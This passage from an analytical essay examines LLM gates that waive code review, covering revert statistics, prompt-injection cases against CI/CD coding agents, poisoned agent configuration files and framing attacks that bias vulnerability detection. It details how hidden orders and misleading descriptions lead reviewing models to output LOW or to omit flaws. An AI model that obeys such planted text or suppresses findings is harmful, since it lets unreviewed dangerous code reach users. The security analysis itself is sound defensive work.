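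Intercom gives the pull request description the most prominent role. One agent judges how well it explains the problem, and another checks whether the diff matches the stated intent. A careful author benefits from both checks. The second could also expose a false description, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, false purposes were the hardest kind of mismatch for models to detect.

Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes as low-risk, because Stark expects that some would be tempted to game the system. An automated agent applies the criteria. It can count lines mechanically, but it needs judgment to decide whether an edit alters log-in logic. If it accepts the author's description of the thirty-day log-in change as a tidy-up, she has in effect classified her own change.

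Stark calls human control of the merge the system's "trust anchor". But he also says engineers merge immediately after approval because they still have the change in mind. The person who merges is therefore often the author, whose merge doesn't provide a second opinion.

Customer.io's gate first measures a change's complexity, then raises the rating if the change touches something sensitive, and then looks for reasons to be confident. Bates lists tests, feature switches, rollback plans and documentation among those reasons. Unlike a test, which passes or fails, a rollback plan may be a description of steps that nobody has tried. If the gate gives weight to that description, an author can get a complex change approved partly by writing the plan well.

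GitLab's proposal gives the model less to decide. The model answers fixed questions about the diff with evidence, and ordinary code is meant to calculate the score. The wider proposal also sets minimum levels for sensitive areas, with High for log-in code and Critical for cryptography and payments. The final level is the higher of the calculated level and the minimum, so a low score could not bring a recognised payment change below Critical. However, the assessment runs only once, even if commits are added later. That does little harm while the level is only advice. If a later policy used the level to waive review, a developer could open a harmless change, receive Low, and then add a risky line.

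Cursor's agent can follow written policies stored in the repository. If a pull request edits a policy, the agent applies the base branch's version to that pull request, so the edit can't relax the rules for it. If the agent can't find that version, it asks for a human. GitHub handles CODEOWNERS in much the same way. This rule protects the policy's text but not the pull request's description, which has no earlier version to use instead.

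### Reverts and the choice of easy changes

All these companies chose which changes their gates could approve, which makes their safety figures hard to interpret. At Vercel, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review and engineers reverted none of them. The company puts the 95% upper bound on the true revert rate at 0.6%. It used Wilson's formula, which gives an upper bound of z²/(n + z²) for zero events in n trials. With z = 1.96 and n = 671, this is 3.84/674.84, or 0.57%, which agrees with the company's rounded figure.

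Vercel's comparison group was 513 low-risk pull requests that did receive review, two of which were reverted. They make up 43% of the low-risk total, so they appear to be the ones whose review was voluntary. Engineers may have asked for review when they felt unsure, in which case the reviewed changes were harder from the start. Two reverts are also too few to show much about the effect of review. If review made no difference, both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The 0.6% bound also still allows a revert rate higher than the reviewed group's 0.39%.

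RADAR has far more data but a more uneven comparison. Adams and colleagues report that its diffs are reverted a third as often as other diffs and cause incidents a fiftieth as often. Selection alone can produce a large difference. In the earlier study by Abreu and colleagues, the half of the diffs with the lowest scores accounted for about 35 of the 305 incidents, or 11.5%. The other half had almost eight times the incident rate, though no LLM reviewer had approved any of the diffs. RADAR applies a stricter limit to most sources and also excludes sensitive code. Much of its advantage may therefore come from selecting safer changes, and the comparison can't show that its reviewer is as good as a person.

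Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, and they don't claim a causal effect. They are less careful when they say that relaxing a risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did not make the system less safe. The revert and incident rates they cite are for all 535,000 reviewed diffs, with no comparison of the periods before and after the change.

A fair test would randomly send a human some of the changes that the gate had already labelled low risk. The trial by Paraspatki and colleagues shows that Meta can randomise reviews in this way. Vercel would find it hard to run a large enough trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reverts from 0.2% to 0.4%, it would need nearly 12,000 low-risk pull requests in each of two groups, which would take more than a year to collect at 400 a week. By comparison, RADAR reviews up to 25,000 diffs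 a day.

The other companies' figures show even less about automatic approval. Intercom reports a revert rate of 0.53% for back-end code written by AI and 5.39% for code written by people. These rates compare who wrote the code, not who reviewed it, and engineers may well give the AI the simpler tasks. Customer.io reports no production incidents after more than 500 AI-approved pull requests. At the incident rate in Abreu and colleagues' data, about 0.17%, 500 ordinary changes would also produce no incident about 43% of the time. The companies may define incidents differently, but 500 is a small sample for such a rare event. Stark gives no revert or incident rates for Ona.

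Reverts also miss some kinds of harm. Engineers revert a change after they notice a problem, and they are less likely to notice one in code that nobody has read. The thirty-day log-in, which a canary would also miss, might stay in place for years.

### Ordinary authors and hostile ones

Even a perfect randomised trial would measure a gate's performance only on the changes that ordinary engineers submit. Vercel's 0 in 671 estimates an average over those changes and their usual descriptions. An attacker starts with one harmful diff d and looks for any text t such that M(p, d, t) = LOW. The average is weak evidence about whether such a text exists, because honest engineers have no reason to search for one.

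An attacker can also choose the diff and may be able to try again. Vercel's classifier costs about $51 a week at 5.4 cents per assessment, which implies about 940 assessments a week. That is about twice the number of pull requests, so the classifier apparently runs more than once on many of them. If a security change had an independent 8% chance of being labelled LOW each time it was reworded, the probability that at least one of ten attempts would succeed would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Real attempts would not be independent, since the same diff will usually get the same label, and repetition might attract attention. But an attacker who can choose among many harmful edits needs only one that the model tends to misclassify.

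Vercel never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, which limits this exposure but does not stop an employee or someone using an employee's account. A successful attack would not show up in the revert rate until somebody discovered it. If the thirty-day log-in had been among the 671 pull requests, Vercel would probably have counted it as a success.

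## Instructions hidden in repository text

The crudest way for an attacker to get a harmful diff past the gate is to order the model to label it LOW. The attacker puts the order in a field the model reads and often hides it from people, for instance in an HTML comment. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that such orders can work on models inside CI/CD pipelines. They have mostly used them to steal keys or run commands, so their results don't transfer directly to a gate that only returns a label.

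### From a text field to an approval

Suppose the developer at the online shop hides an order to answer LOW in the description of her thirty-day log-in change. The order could take effect in five steps:

1. She opens the pull request, which starts a workflow. GitHub passes the workflow the description along with other facts about the event.
2. The workflow copies the description into the gap the team left for it in the prompt. Some workflows let the model fetch the text with a tool instead, which puts the same words into its input slightly later.
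3. The model processes the prompt, the description and the diff as one sequence. If it follows the order, it writes LOW, perhaps with a plausible rationale.
4. A script checks that the answer is one of the permitted labels, and LOW is.
5. The decision policy approves the change, because it treats any valid label as the gate's assessment of the diff.

By the fifth step, the policy has no way to distinguish a label based on the diff from one the developer dictated.

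Stealing a key through an agent takes more steps than attacking a gate. The agent has to call a tool, the tool has to reach the key, and something such as a public comment has to carry the key out. A sandbox or a missing permission can stop the theft at any of these steps. An attack on a gate needs none of them, and it is harder to notice afterwards than a key in a public comment because a false LOW looks like any other LOW.

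Checking the model's output protects an agent more than it protects a gate. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper give a sample workflow from Datadog in which a model reads a pull request's title and classifies the request as a new feature, a bug fix or documentation. A script rejects any other answer, so a title can't pass a command through the model's output, but it can still get a bug fix classified as documentation. That error would do little harm in a filing system, but a gate with the same kind of check would accept an answer of LOW that the repository text had dictated.

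### Attacks on live pipelines

For *GitInject*, researchers at Virginia Tech and the AI Sequrity Company attacked working pipelines instead of simulated ones. For each run, they created a new GitHub repository, installed a workflow for an AI agent, and opened a pull request or issue containing the attack. They recorded what the agent did, then deleted the repository. The attacker was an outsider with no access to the main branch or the secrets, and no maintainer had to approve the workflow before it ran.

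The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and Cline, which ran on OpenAI's models. Of the eleven named attacks, six used configuration files and five used the text of pull requests or issues. Some were designed to steal credentials, and others to list the owner's private repositories, run up the owner's bill with a very long description, or get a planted flaw through review.

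The researchers tested 23 pairs of attacks and workflows, and 15 worked on at least one model. The last two columns of the table leave out the billing attack, which worked on all four providers' agents.

| Agent | Pairings that worked | Orders in pull request or issue text | Orders in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 of 7 | None of four attacks, on any of three models | Both attacks on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, neither on Opus 4.7 |
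| Codex | 5 of 5 | Both attacks on GPT-4o mini, neither on GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 | Both attacks on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, neither on GPT-5.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 5 of 8 | One of four attacks on 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, none on 3.1 Pro | Both attacks on all three models |
| Cline | 2 of 3 | Listing private repositories worked and stealing a token failed, on GPT-4o mini | Not tested |

The second column is a poor basis for ranking the providers, because a pairing counts as a success if the attack worked on any one model. Codex's five out of five depends on older models. The four attacks tried on GPT-5.4 all failed, and the researchers ran the fifth, the billing attack, only on GPT-5.

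The Gemini Flash results matter most for deployment gates. Both Flash models left a security flaw out of their reviews when the description told them to. This was the only attack through ordinary text that worked on them, as neither revealed a key when a description or issue asked for one. It was also the attack most similar to asking a gate for a LOW rating. Vercel's classifier also uses a Gemini model, though a different model version and prompt could give a different result.

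The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub each attack worked either every time or never on a given model. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43% per attempt, by the formula Vercel used for its reverts. The researchers also had a model reword two of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways each. Every version failed when placed in the description, which suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance there did not depend on the exact wording.

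Live testing also showed how much the system around a model affects whether an attack works. The researchers ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task both on GitHub and through three simulated test suites. Fourteen succeeded on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, detected four of these and wrongly predicted success for eight others, while InjecAgent and ToolEmu detected none. The comparison put the simulators at a disadvantage because six of its ten attack tasks depended on something that exists only on a real runner, such as a credential left in a settings file. It shows that simulators can miss attacks of this kind, but not how often they would be wrong about attacks in general.

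### When a pull request instructs its own reviewer

Coding agents look in a repository for a file that explains how to work on the project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. A team might use this file to tell the agent which tests to run or which style to follow, and the agent treats its contents as instructions from the project's operators.

*GitInject*'s main finding is that an outsider can write the agent's configuration file. Before the agent starts, the workflow checks out the code as it would look after the merge, including any configuration file that the pull request adds or changes. The agent loads this file as the project's own guidance before it examines the pull request, so an unapproved pull request can supply the instructions the agent follows when reviewing it.

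In one experiment, a pull request added code to protect a website against forged requests, but the code compared secret tokens in a way that could let an attacker work out a token by measuring response times. The pull request also added a configuration file with an instruction for the reviewer to leave that class of flaw to another team. Claude wrote in its review that the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only minor points. When the researchers left out the configuration file, Claude reported the flaw.

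The researchers also sent identical orders through both routes to the seven models that had obeyed a configuration file. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the model obeyed the order in the file but not in the description. Training a model to distrust descriptions helps little here, because the surrounding software presents the outsider's file as the owner's instructions. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both orders, so a team can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

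Two of the Claude attacks also worked through configuration files on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in all five runs each. On Hugging Face, the instruction to steal a token also worked when it was in the description. The researchers suspect that the agent there treats descriptions and operator instructions alike, but they did not confirm this.

A related weakness came up at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, a settings file in a repository could make older versions of Gemini CLI run commands before their sandbox started.

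Whether this affects a gate depends on how the team built it. A gate that sends one prompt to a provider's model doesn't need to load configuration files. A gate built on a coding agent may load them if it works inside a checkout of the proposed code. GitHub avoids this trust error by reading CODEOWNERS from the base branch, and Cursor does the same for its approval policies. The same rule would work for an agent's configuration if it covered every file the agent loads.

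### Taking away the power to merge

A team might try to make an AI reviewer safe by letting it comment but not merge. *GitInject* tested this against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and all nine still achieved their original aims. Four of them targeted the review's judgment, and the agent's reviews still left out the planted flaw. Restricting the agent's tools did not stop these four either, because the agent needs no tool to leave a flaw out of its review.

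An engineer who reads the misleading review may still find the flaw by examining the code, but if only a decision policy reads it, the code may go unexamined. Taking away the reviewing model's merge permission or its tools therefore doesn't stop a label-only gate from acting on a false LOW label.

The researchers discarded one attack that came closer to a release decision than any they counted. A workflow prompted Claude to repair failing builds and gave it the error messages from the tests. Text in one of those messages led Claude to move a *release tag*, a named marker for a version of the software, to unreviewed code. Anyone whose software was set to use that tag would then have received that code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork.

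The researchers dropped the attack because it requires permission to push code, which the outside attacker they assumed did not have. An employee has that permission, and so does anyone using a stolen employee account. Error messages are also easy to mistake for trusted text, because they seem to come from the test system even when whoever wrote the change also wrote the message.

### The public cases

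The best-documented cases began with *PromptPwnd*, the security company Aikido's name for a weakness it disclosed in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how an attacker could use an issue to take control of the agent that sorted bug reports for Google's Gemini CLI project. In the incident known as Clinejection, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool in February 2026. *GitInject*, citing Cline's post-mortem, describes an attack chain that combined prompt injection, a poisoned cache and stolen credentials.

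In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported on Comment and Control, in which the researcher Guan took secrets from three coding agents. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists the fields and secrets involved. Hamsen and colleagues gave Datadog's account of an attack on the company's repositories. Owen's *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (2026) summarises a press report on hidden commands that the security company Radware found in 61 repositories.

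| Case | Input | Trust error | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, December 2025 | Issue title and body | An agent read an outsider's text while it held keys and could edit issues | In a test, the agent published the keys in the issue | Google fixed its workflow within four days; Aikido advises fewer tools and less powerful tokens |
| Clinejection, February 2026 | Text in a field that outsiders control | An agent acted on the text, and the pipeline later reused files that the attacker had altered | Stolen credentials and an unauthorised release | For a similar Cline workflow, *GitInject* recommends that only members and owners can start the agent |
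| Datadog's issue triage, February 2026 | Issue body | A workflow gave an outsider's text to an agent that assigns issues to teams | None, since the model refused | None reported for triage; its limited permissions would have contained the damage |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Pull request titles, issues and comments | Agents read outsiders' text while they held secrets and could post or commit | Secrets leaked through comments and a commit | A short list of allowed tools, fewer secrets, and human approval for outgoing actions |
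| 61 repositories, September 2026 | HTML comments in issues, pull requests and comments | Workflows pasted the text into shell scripts | Evidence that commands ran in two cases | Keep the text out of shell code and limit the workflow's permissions |

In the last case, someone posted at least 83 items, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. The hidden commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text into a script. This was the same kind of script injection that hit Nx, on a larger scale. It shows that attackers will send the same text to many repositories at once, but it is not evidence about prompt injection, because no model was involved.

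Daelman calls PromptPwnd the first confirmed "real-world demonstration" that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline. Aikido attacked a private copy of a real workflow using test credentials, so nobody lost anything. Aikido sells a scanner for this weakness, so its claim that at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected calls for some caution.

Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog recommend that teams write untrusted text to a file and have the model read the file, instead of pasting the text into the prompt. This advice conflicts with Daelman's finding that when a team let any user start Claude Code, an attacker could almost always obtain a powerful token, even if Claude had fetched the text itself. A file has the same weakness here as an environment variable, because the model still reads the text.

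Comment and Control describes an attack on Claude Code Security Review, an agent that resembles a deployment gate because it examines proposed changes for security problems. An instruction in a pull request's title led the agent to reveal keys in a comment. An attacker could also try to use the title to suppress a finding, though the disclosed attack targeted the keys.

*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) describes another such weakness, from July 2026, in which public issues led agents to post private data as comments. Nobody had confirmed a real attack that used it.

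### The attempt on Datadog

The account that attacked Datadog, hackerbot-claw, described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. InfoQ (2026) reports that it ran code in five of the seven repositories it targeted in late February. At least some of these attacks exploited ordinary workflow flaws, including its successful attack on Datadog, which it carried out through file names.

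Datadog's BewAIre system checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious changes. It takes each diff, adds context, and uses two stages of language-model analysis to classify the change as benign or malicious. Malicious verdicts go to Datadog's security staff. BewAIre flagged the first of the hostile pull requests 33 seconds after it opened, but the pipeline had tried to run the attacker's command at 17 seconds. That attempt failed, but a second pull request succeeded 18 minutes later, and the attacker pushed a harmless commit. BewAIre's warning was useful, but the system was not in a position to block the change.

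About two hours after the first pull request, the same account opened two issues aimed at the agent that assigns Datadog's bug reports to teams. One told the agent to label every open issue, and the other told it to add an owner to CODEOWNERS. Both also dictated the agent's answer, including the team to name and a high confidence level. In a deployment gate, this would amount to dictating the label. Meta's RADAR also relies on its LLM reviewer's stated confidence, but a model that follows an instruction about its label might also follow one about its confidence.

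Claude recognised both issues as attacks and carried on with its normal work. Hamsen and colleagues conclude that the workflow "was not vulnerable to prompt injection", but two refusals are too few to show that. They cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 0.24% per attempt, and the model would refuse two attacks in a row 99.5% of the time.

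### What attackers have tried so far

These cases show that text from outsiders reaches models in working pipelines and can steer them into leaking secrets or misusing tools. None shows an attacker changing a deployment classifier's label in the wild. The nearest evidence is a count of injection attempts. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million public GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents.

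They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Seventeen were aimed at agents that sort issues, five at agents that run in CI workflows and two at agents that review code. The other 19 were aimed at any agent that read them. Stealing secrets was the most common aim, with 19 attacks, and another 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, such as promoting the attacker's repositories. Nine attacks named the target's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow first. An employee could prepare an attack on a company's gate in the same way if the gate's prompt is in a repository the employee can read.

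When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model followed 19% of them and the other four followed none. Small models are a natural choice for a gate that has to classify hundreds of changes a week. None of the attacks worked after the researchers removed the HTML comments, because the comments contained the attacks. An attacker could put the same instructions in visible text instead.

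The count probably misses the attacks most relevant to gates. It covers only public repositories, whereas a company is likely to run its gate on private code. It also excludes instructions in plain view and anything in commit messages. A language model did the first screening, so any attack it misclassified as harmless would be missing too. The low count is therefore weak evidence of what a dishonest employee might try.

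Two-thirds of the hidden text addressed to agents came from projects coordinating their own agents. One agent might leave a hidden marker to tell another that it has taken on a task. Across ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can write an identical marker, so an agent that accepts one without verifying it could be accepting a stranger's approval. A program could check which account posted the comment before accepting the marker.

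## Persuasive descriptions that contain no instructions

A *framing attack* is a misleading description that contains no instructions but biases the model's judgment of the code. For example, the developer at the online shop could describe the thirty-day log-in change in her pull request as a tidy-up of the session settings, and the gate may label it LOW because of that description.

### Why a description deserves some weight

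A description often contains information that the diff lacks. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, point out that it may explain a change's purpose, intended behaviour and assumptions. The shop's diff shows a 1 becoming a 30, but not whether the site will still ask for a password before a purchase, which a reviewer would want to know. A model that ignored such information in descriptions would judge honest changes less well.

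Probability theory gives a way to work out how much weight the answer deserves. Write d for the diff and t for the description. Then

odds(risky | d, t) = odds(risky | d) × P(t | d, risky) / P(t | d, safe).

Suppose that, judging from the diff alone, a change has a 20% chance of being risky, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that honest engineers call a change a tidy-up four times as often when it is safe as when it is risky. Describing this change as a tidy-up then lowers the odds to 1 to 16, or about 6%. If the team waives review below 10%, the change skips review. But a dishonest author would write "tidy-up" whether the change is safe or risky, so her description is not evidence of safety and the risk stays at 20%.

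An LLM gate has the same difficulty, although it doesn't carry out this calculation. If it gives every description the weight that suits an honest author, it gives too much weight to descriptions by dishonest authors, and the wording doesn't show which kind of author wrote a description.

An injection detector can't help here, because the description contains no command. Developers write "this tidies up the session settings" every day, and a detector that flagged it would flag much of the repository. The misleading part of a description may even be true. In one of Shahriar and colleagues' tests, it was an accurate remark about development work in general and made no claim about the code.

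### Telling a model that the code is secure

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, first measured the effect outside any pipeline. They took 497 source files from real projects, 247 with a known vulnerability and 250 in which the developers had fixed one. The vulnerabilities were common web flaws, such as SQL injection, and memory errors in C. Half the fixes changed five lines or fewer, so a vulnerable file and its fixed version could look almost identical.

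Six models examined each of the 497 files under five wordings of the prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. One wording was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it was secure. The table compares the neutral wording with the strongest reassurance, which stated that the code was free of the type of flaw under study.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told secure | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, told secure |
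|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The two newest models are better evidence about gates that teams might run today than GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model whose collapse is the most striking result. Sonnet 4.5 missed about one vulnerable file in 40 under the neutral prompt and one in four after the reassurance. Opus 4.5 fell only 6.9 percentage points on vulnerable files, which was not statistically significant, though its fall on fixed files was. A milder hint that the code was secure moved four of the models by less than two points, but GPT-4o-mini fell to 74.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell to 14.6%.

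The high detection rates in the neutral column are much less impressive given how often the models also flagged fixed files. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files and 95.7% of the fixed ones. Some alarms on fixed files were correct, since a file with one flaw fixed may contain another. The researchers checked 240 alarms on fixed files by hand and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. The rest were mistakes, most often because the model overlooked a safety check in the code or made false claims about what the code did.

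Even when the models correctly flagged a vulnerable file, their justification often missed the real flaw. Under the neutral prompt, this happened in between 46% (Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of correct detections. Sonnet 4.5 gave the right reason for 42.4% of its detections under the neutral prompt and 58.5% after the reassurance. Multiplying these by its detection rates shows that it identified the actual flaw in about 41% of vulnerable files before the reassurance and 44% after. For Opus 4.5, the figures are about 52% and 55%. The net drop in these two models' detections therefore came entirely from correct verdicts with wrong justifications.

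GPT-4o-mini lost real detections as well. After the reassurance it identified the actual flaw in just 8 of the 247 files.

Detections with mistaken explanations still matter to a deployment gate, because the gate's decision depends only on the label. The alarm sends the change to an engineer, who may find the real problem while looking for the one described, or may dismiss the alarm because the explanation makes no sense.

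The table also suggests that the reassurance raised the amount of suspicion a model needed before it flagged a file, and left its ability to tell vulnerable code from fixed code about the same. For Opus 4.5, the reassurance cut the odds of flagging a vulnerable file by a factor of about 2.8 and the odds of flagging a fixed file by about 3.0. The other models show a similar pattern, though the factor differs from model to model.

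### Framing, anchoring and halo effects

Shahriar and colleagues looked at which kinds of surrounding text have this effect. They tested eight models on C/C++, Java and Python code. For C/C++, they used 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts. They had 1,242 vulnerable examples in Java and 970 in Python but no harmless ones, so they could measure false alarms only in C/C++.

Alexopoulos and colleagues borrowed three effects from the psychology of human judgment. The *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by how someone presents a question. *Anchoring* is the influence of an earlier answer on a later one. The *halo effect* is the tendency to let a good impression of a person affect judgments about unrelated matters, such as the quality of a piece of code. They use "framing" for all such influences, so a framing attack can draw on any of them.

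For each effect, the researchers wrote two pairs of prompts. Each pair had a reassuring version and an alarming one, and the code stayed the same.

| Effect | What differed between the reassuring and alarming versions | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The benefit of recognising safe code, or the cost of missing a flaw; a request to confirm that code follows security guidelines, or to find violations | 33.2% |
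| Anchoring | An earlier analysis that marked the code safe, or vulnerable; checks that the code had passed, or failed | 23.5% |
| Halo | A senior security engineer as author, or a new junior developer; an established contributor, or a newcomer with a poor record | 18.4% |

The percentages in the last column are easy to misread. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable examples that a model flags. Let R₊ be a model's recall with the reassuring text, R₋ its recall with the alarming text, and R₀ its recall with a neutral prompt. Susceptibility is the average of

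|R₋ − R₊| / R₀

over the languages and pairs of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged 73.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under the neutral prompt. It flagged 53.5% when the prompt stressed the benefit of recognising safe code and 67.1% when the prompt stressed the cost of missing a flaw. The gap is 13.6 percentage points, and dividing by 73.1% gives a susceptibility of about 19%. So 33.2% doesn't mean that framing hid a third of the vulnerabilities. The same gap in points also produces a larger percentage for a model that detects little to begin with.

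R₀ − R₊ would be a more useful measure for a gate, because a dishonest author wants to lower detection and has no use for the alarming text. In the Sonnet 4.6 example this is 19.6 points, more than the gap between the two versions. Averaged over the eight models, stressing the benefit of recognising safe code lowered recall in C and C++ by about 25 points from neutral, while stressing the consequences of a miss hardly changed it. By contrast, most of the gap between asking for violations and asking for compliance came from the alarming version, which raised recall by about 16 points.

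Framing pushed every model in the expected direction, but the halo effect was less predictable. The five open models and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly flagged more when the prompt named a junior author, while GPT 5.2 flagged slightly more when it named a senior security engineer. Sonnet 4.6 barely moved overall, because the two authors changed its verdict on different functions and the changes nearly cancelled out. An author therefore can't rely on stated credentials to reduce flagging.

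Anchoring depended on how firmly the prompt stated the earlier result. An explicit verdict of "safe" lowered Sonnet 4.6's recall by about 12 points, while a statement that the code had passed its checks lowered it by 2. GPT 5.2 again shifted away from the earlier verdict, flagging less code when that verdict was "vulnerable".

### Bias or sensible caution?

Shahriar and colleagues found that recall and false alarms rose and fell almost exactly together, with a slope of 0.994 when they plotted one change against the other. They use this to answer the argument that a model may reasonably look harder at a junior developer's code. Closer inspection of harmless code would find nothing, they reply, so false alarms shouldn't rise. Usually between 49% and 55% of the functions a model flagged were vulnerable, whatever the surrounding text. Half the functions in the test were vulnerable, so flagging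 at random would have done about as well.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because false alarms can rise along with detections even when a reviewer uses the evidence sensibly. A reviewer who can't tell two functions apart, and who has good reason to suspect their author, should flag both more readily. In the formula above, evidence about the author multiplies the odds for sound and faulty code alike.

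The models' explanations are a better argument. They suggest that naming the senior engineer did not make the models read the code more closely, since closer reading should have produced better reasons. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named the senior engineer as author. It identified the real flaw in two of them, came close in two more, and described the wrong problem in the other five. In the researchers' example, the code could crash on duplicate names, but the model reported a memory error that did not exist.

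The experiment also paired every function with both versions of the text, so the supposed author was unrelated to the code's quality. Any change of verdict was a mistake in that setting, though judging code partly by its author might help a team with reliable authorship records.

### Flaws that are easier to talk a model out of

Some flaws were harder to hide than others. Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common classes of flaw in C and C++ into those a model can recognise from a familiar pattern and those it can find only by following what the program does. The first group includes writing past the end of a block of memory and releasing the same memory twice. The second includes dividing by zero, using memory after releasing it, and letting outside input trigger a check that crashes the program.

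The author's reputation (the halo effect) changed recall by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that take reasoning to detect and 8.6 points for those with a familiar pattern. An earlier verdict (anchoring) changed it by 16.8 and 10.5 points, respectively. Reputation had the most effect on division by zero, use-after-free, crashes caused by a failed check, and poor handling of exceptional conditions. An earlier verdict had the most effect on crashes caused by a failed check, information leaks, and arithmetic overflow.

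The researchers suggest that models are less certain about flaws that need reasoning, so a small push can reverse the verdict. That seems plausible, but part of the difference is a ceiling effect. Models already caught about 91% of the pattern-based flaws under the neutral prompt, so alarming text could add little. The grouping is also a matter of judgment. The researchers put race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first, in the pattern group, and many programmers would disagree. Wording can also make models miss pattern-based flaws. Stressing the benefit of recognising safe code lowered recall by about 30 points for one group and 27 for the other.

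The thirty-day log-in is probably one of the harder flaws to catch. No pattern in the code marks 30 as worse than 1, so the gate has to infer what the number controls and why a long session is dangerous.

### Claims made in the pull request itself

In the notation M(p, d, t), the experiments so far put the misleading words in the prompt p, which the team normally writes. An author controls only the diff and t. Models may give words in p and t different weight. *GitInject* found that the same instruction worked more often from a configuration file than from a description.

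*SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) uses a more suitable design. It reverses real security fixes to reintroduce known vulnerabilities, then presents each change to a reviewing agent with different descriptions. Comparing the agent's decisions across descriptions of the same diff separates approvals caused by a misleading description from those caused by a flaw that is hard to see.

Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a similar test on 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects. They submitted 17 to Claude Code and 16 to CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, as changes to private copies of the repositories. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The three that CodeRabbit let through exposed an unrelated bug in its software.

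Crude persuasion failed in 264 tests that used combinations of appeals to authority, assurances that the code was correct, and misleading statements of purpose. Only one change did better than it had with the bare description, and CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five repeats. The claims sometimes counted against a change. Claude Code had approved one change with a bare description, but rejected it when the description claimed to add a protection that the diff removed. In another review, Claude Code treated an author's mention of security credentials as a reason for suspicion.

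By contrast, the reviewers accepted 32 of the 33 changes when the descriptions were tailored to each change. Four of those had also passed with a bare description, so the wording can explain the other 28. The reviewers approved none of those 28 once the researchers withheld the added text. That text included commit messages and code comments, so a gate that ignored only the description would still have received some of it.

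The crude claims' failure seems to conflict with the controlled study, where a bare assertion that the code was secure reduced Sonnet 4.5's detections by a fifth. Where the claims appeared may explain the different results, since the assertion was in the prompt in the controlled study and the crude claims were in a stranger's pull request in the second. But the reviewers in the second study could also search the repository and its history, which the models in the first could not. The experiments don't show which difference mattered more.

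Shahriar and colleagues also put their misleading text in the metadata fields that an author fills in. They simulated a review tool and counted how often a model changed its verdict to safe on functions that it had correctly flagged without any metadata. A framing statement in the description reversed between 25% and 92% of these verdicts, depending on the model. Combining it with a prestigious author's name and a report of passed checks reversed 75% to 97% for the open models, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for GPT 5.2 and 16% for Sonnet 4.6. More reassurance doesn't always have more effect, since the framing statement alone reversed 33% of Sonnet 4.6's verdicts.

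These rates probably overstate the effect of the deception. The baseline had no metadata, and an honest description might have reversed some of the verdicts too. Models also vary a little from run to run, and because the test started only from flagged functions, every chance reversal counted as a success for the attacker. A comparison with an ordinary, accurate description of the same code, along the lines of *SEVRA-BENCH*, would have addressed both problems.

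Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test their descriptions on people, though they expect people would find them suspicious. Such suspicion would not help where a gate's approval waives human review.

### Do newer models resist?

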